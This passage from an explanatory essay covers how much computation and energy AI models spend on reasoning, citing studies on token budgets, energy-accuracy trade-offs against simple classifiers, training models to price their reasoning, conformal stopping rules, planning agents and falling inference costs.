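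|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 | 33.7 | |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 | 46.8 | 1,900 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 | 33.1 | 4,000 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 | 25.8 | 6,000 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 | 20.3 | 9,900 |

Accuracy keeps rising with more reasoning, but accuracy per joule peaks at about 4,000 tokens. Stopping there is best only if energy is fixed and the supply of equally valuable questions is endless. Someone with a single set of questions would get 86% of them wrong by stopping at that point. They should continue as long as the next right answer is worth more than it costs, which is the rule for the value of computation. Even at the last step, an additional right answer takes 2.75 watt-hours, or about a twentieth of a cent of electricity.

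Each output token also takes more energy when the input is long. A typical request to the coding agent GitHub Copilot contains about 68,000 tokens of earlier material. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicts that an output token takes nearly 12 times as much energy with that much input as with 5,000 tokens. An agent can therefore save energy by dropping material it no longer needs, at the risk of dropping something that matters.

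### When a simple model is enough

Some tasks don't need a language model. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, compared ways of sorting 378 public comments into 14 topics. The comments were about where Germany should store its nuclear waste. They trained several simple models on half of the comments. The best of these used a small existing network to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then added them up with fitted weights, much as regression does with cues. Eleven language models received the list of topics but no examples. All the models then classified the other half.

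| Model | Accuracy | Energy for 189 comments (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple model | 57% | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (with reasoning) | 46% | 702 |

The simple model was the most accurate and used about 1/400 as much energy as the best language model. Reasoning didn't help. The DeepSeek model used more than 14 times as much energy as the larger Qwen model and got fewer comments right.

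The simple model had the advantage of 189 labelled examples, and the figures leave out the energy used to train the models. The language models are also much weaker than today's. On four other sets of texts, at least one language model beat the simple ones. The best language model sorted news articles with 88% accuracy, compared with 83% for the simple model, but used about 16,000 times as much energy.

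That ratio is unfavorable to the language model, but the amounts of energy are small. The model used 34 watt-hours on 200 articles and got ten more right, so each additional right answer took 3.4 watt-hours, which costs less than a tenth of a cent. A newspaper that wanted its archive sorted correctly might be willing to pay that. For the nuclear waste comments, the extra energy did not improve accuracy.

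### Whether models ration their effort

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models decide which questions deserve their effort, a choice they never face when they receive one question at a time. They gave seven models maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single token budget for each exam. Each question was labelled with its point value, and the models could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later.

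A good strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token. A 10-point question that takes 500 tokens offers five times as many points per token as a 12-point question that takes 3,000. The models mostly worked through the questions in order. With 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, meaning that later questions tended to get fewer tokens. The correlation between points and tokens was only 0.11. With five questions, the correlation with position was just −0.17, so order mattered more when more questions shared the budget.

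As a result, the models missed many questions they could have answered. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. In one set of 10-question exams, the models did no better than chance at choosing the questions that would earn the most points per token. They also used 32% of their reasoning tokens on questions they got wrong even when given each one alone with a large budget.

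Fan and colleagues also told the models to plan. The smaller models then spread their effort over more questions, but didn't favour the valuable ones. With 20 questions, asking each one separately with an equal share of the budget worked better, raising scores by 5 points on average. Some of that gain may have come from removing the distraction of the other questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report a much better result in *TasteVal*, which tests how well AIs choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks, designing experiments and drawing conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computation for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

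Both findings can be true. Fan and colleagues tested only DeepSeek and Qwen models, most of them far weaker than Opus 5.5, so greater capability may explain part of the difference. The decisions also differ. Each result gives a researcher a natural moment to compare options for the next experiment, but a model in the middle of a hard exam question gets no such signal and has to interrupt its own work to move on.

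The two studies also measure different things. *TasteVal* measures the computation that experiments use, so a model could do well while generating far more tokens than it needed to choose those experiments. A model can also beat human experts and still fall far short of the best possible choice, which is closer to the standard Fan and colleagues apply. Giving Opus 5.5 the exam would show how much of the difference comes from capability.

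### Training models to count the cost

If developers reward a model only for right answers, its reasoning is free as far as training is concerned. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, add a price. If x is a question, y its right answer and z the model's reasoning, the reward is

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z).

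The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's log probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.01, reasoning that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 1.39, so it is worth up to 139 tokens. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 gains only 0.095, which is worth nine tokens.

In training, the model makes four attempts at each question, and the method keeps those with an above-average reward. It then trains the model to imitate them and repeats the process. Since P(y | x) is the same for all four attempts, it doesn't affect which ones the method keeps. A short successful attempt earns a higher reward than a long one, so the model can learn to be brief only if some of its attempts are already short.

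On questions about science, common sense, maths and logic, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 146 reasoning tokens and 63.5% accuracy after this training. With a similar method that rewarded only right answers, it averaged 215 tokens and 61.9%. The 32% reduction in tokens exceeds the margin of error, but the difference in accuracy does not. The training also widened the gap in length between answers to easy and hard questions, so the models did not just shorten every answer by the same amount.

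This method considers each question separately, so it doesn't teach a model to save tokens for later questions. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, train for that directly, using exams of three questions with a shared budget:

1. Before each question, the model predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. It can also decide to skip the question.
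2. The model first learns these predictions from examples based on how many tokens solutions actually took. Questions that it repeatedly fails become examples of when to skip.
3. Reinforcement learning then gives a point for each right answer, but only if the model also predicted the cost correctly.

The table gives average scores out of 3 when the harder questions came first. Every row except the last is for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

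| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Trained only to answer correctly | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Trained to predict costs too | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without this training | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct answers that fit within the token budget. Predicting token use added a lot when tokens were scarce, but slightly lowered the score when they were less scarce. The small model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 400 times its size, though this is weak evidence of their mathematical ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher when the questions included easier ones and the budget was 1,024 tokens.

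The model also had to answer the exam questions in a fixed order. It could skip a hard question but couldn't return to it with leftover tokens, so this training addresses only part of the problem that Fan and colleagues found.

### Stopping rules and planners

Developers can also leave the model as it is and decide from outside when to stop it, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method determines when to stop. It repeatedly estimates the model's confidence in its current answer. The model stops and answers if confidence rises above an upper threshold, and gives up if confidence falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to keep making progress to continue.

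To set the upper threshold, the method tries many possible values on a set of questions with known answers. For each value, it counts how often the model would have stopped with a wrong answer. It then adds a safety margin, because a small sample can contain unusually few errors by chance. If the true error rate were 10%, for example, a test on 50 questions would show two errors or fewer about 11% of the time. Among the values that remain acceptable, the method picks the one that wastes the fewest tokens. It sets the lower threshold similarly, by limiting how often the model gives up on questions it would have solved.

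This guarantees with high probability that the error rate stays below the user's limit, if new questions resemble the test questions. When Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on questions with short reasoning and applied them to questions with longer reasoning, the lower threshold became less reliable. The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so it doesn't protect against a few disastrous errors.

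The lower threshold saved the most when half or more of the questions were too hard for the model. With only an upper threshold, the model often used its whole budget on such questions without its confidence reaching that threshold. Fan and colleagues found the same kind of waste in their exams. Routing answers between verifiers that use little compute and verifiers that use a lot relies on a similar pair of thresholds.

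On longer tasks, an agent has to choose among many possible next steps. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) divide the work between a controller and several workers, all run by language models. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the workers have found, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use, and assigns the work. The controller's own calls to the model count against the same budget, so planning leaves less for the workers.

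They tested the system on ProgramBench, in which an agent must reconstruct whole programs. With GPT-5.5, the system passed 71.5% of tests, compared with 63.7% for an agent that had the same workers and budget but chose each step in a single call. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 58%. On three other benchmarks, the system's average gain over the single-call agent was between 3.6 and 4.2 points.

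The gains grew with larger budgets, but on small ones the computation used for planning could outweigh its benefit. This is a practical example of the regress in deciding how long to think. The comparison counted calls to the model, which vary in length, so it doesn't show whether the planner would do better with equal energy.

### What falling prices change

Accuracy is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

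When thinking costs less, it is worth doing more of it. If each evaluation costs the wind farm 2, it should accept the first offer of at least 80, which takes five evaluations on average. If the cost falls 13-fold, to about 0.15, it should wait for an offer of at least 94.5, which takes about 18. On average, it then evaluates 3.6 times as many offers, but its total cost falls from 10 to 2.8 and it gets a better offer.

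The price has fallen faster than the energy use of a typical model. Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per point scored among the models they tested, which came out between July 2024 and August 2026. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Yang and Armour's trend includes every model, many of which use more energy to score higher. But the best models used between 1/32 and 1/5 as much energy per point as the oldest ones.

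Electricity is also only a small part of the cost. For the four platforms that Yang and Armour compared at equal speed, the processors cost $24,000 to $34,000, while a year's electricity for them cost $500 to $1,700. Cheaper or better-used hardware can therefore make an answer much cheaper, even if the energy it takes hardly changes.

As tokens get cheaper, it becomes more worthwhile to reason through a problem instead of using a simple method, and to check an answer twice instead of once. Cheaper tokens help less with questions that need new evidence. If a turbine blade has to be tested for months, an AI can think about the results at almost no cost, but it still has to wait for them.
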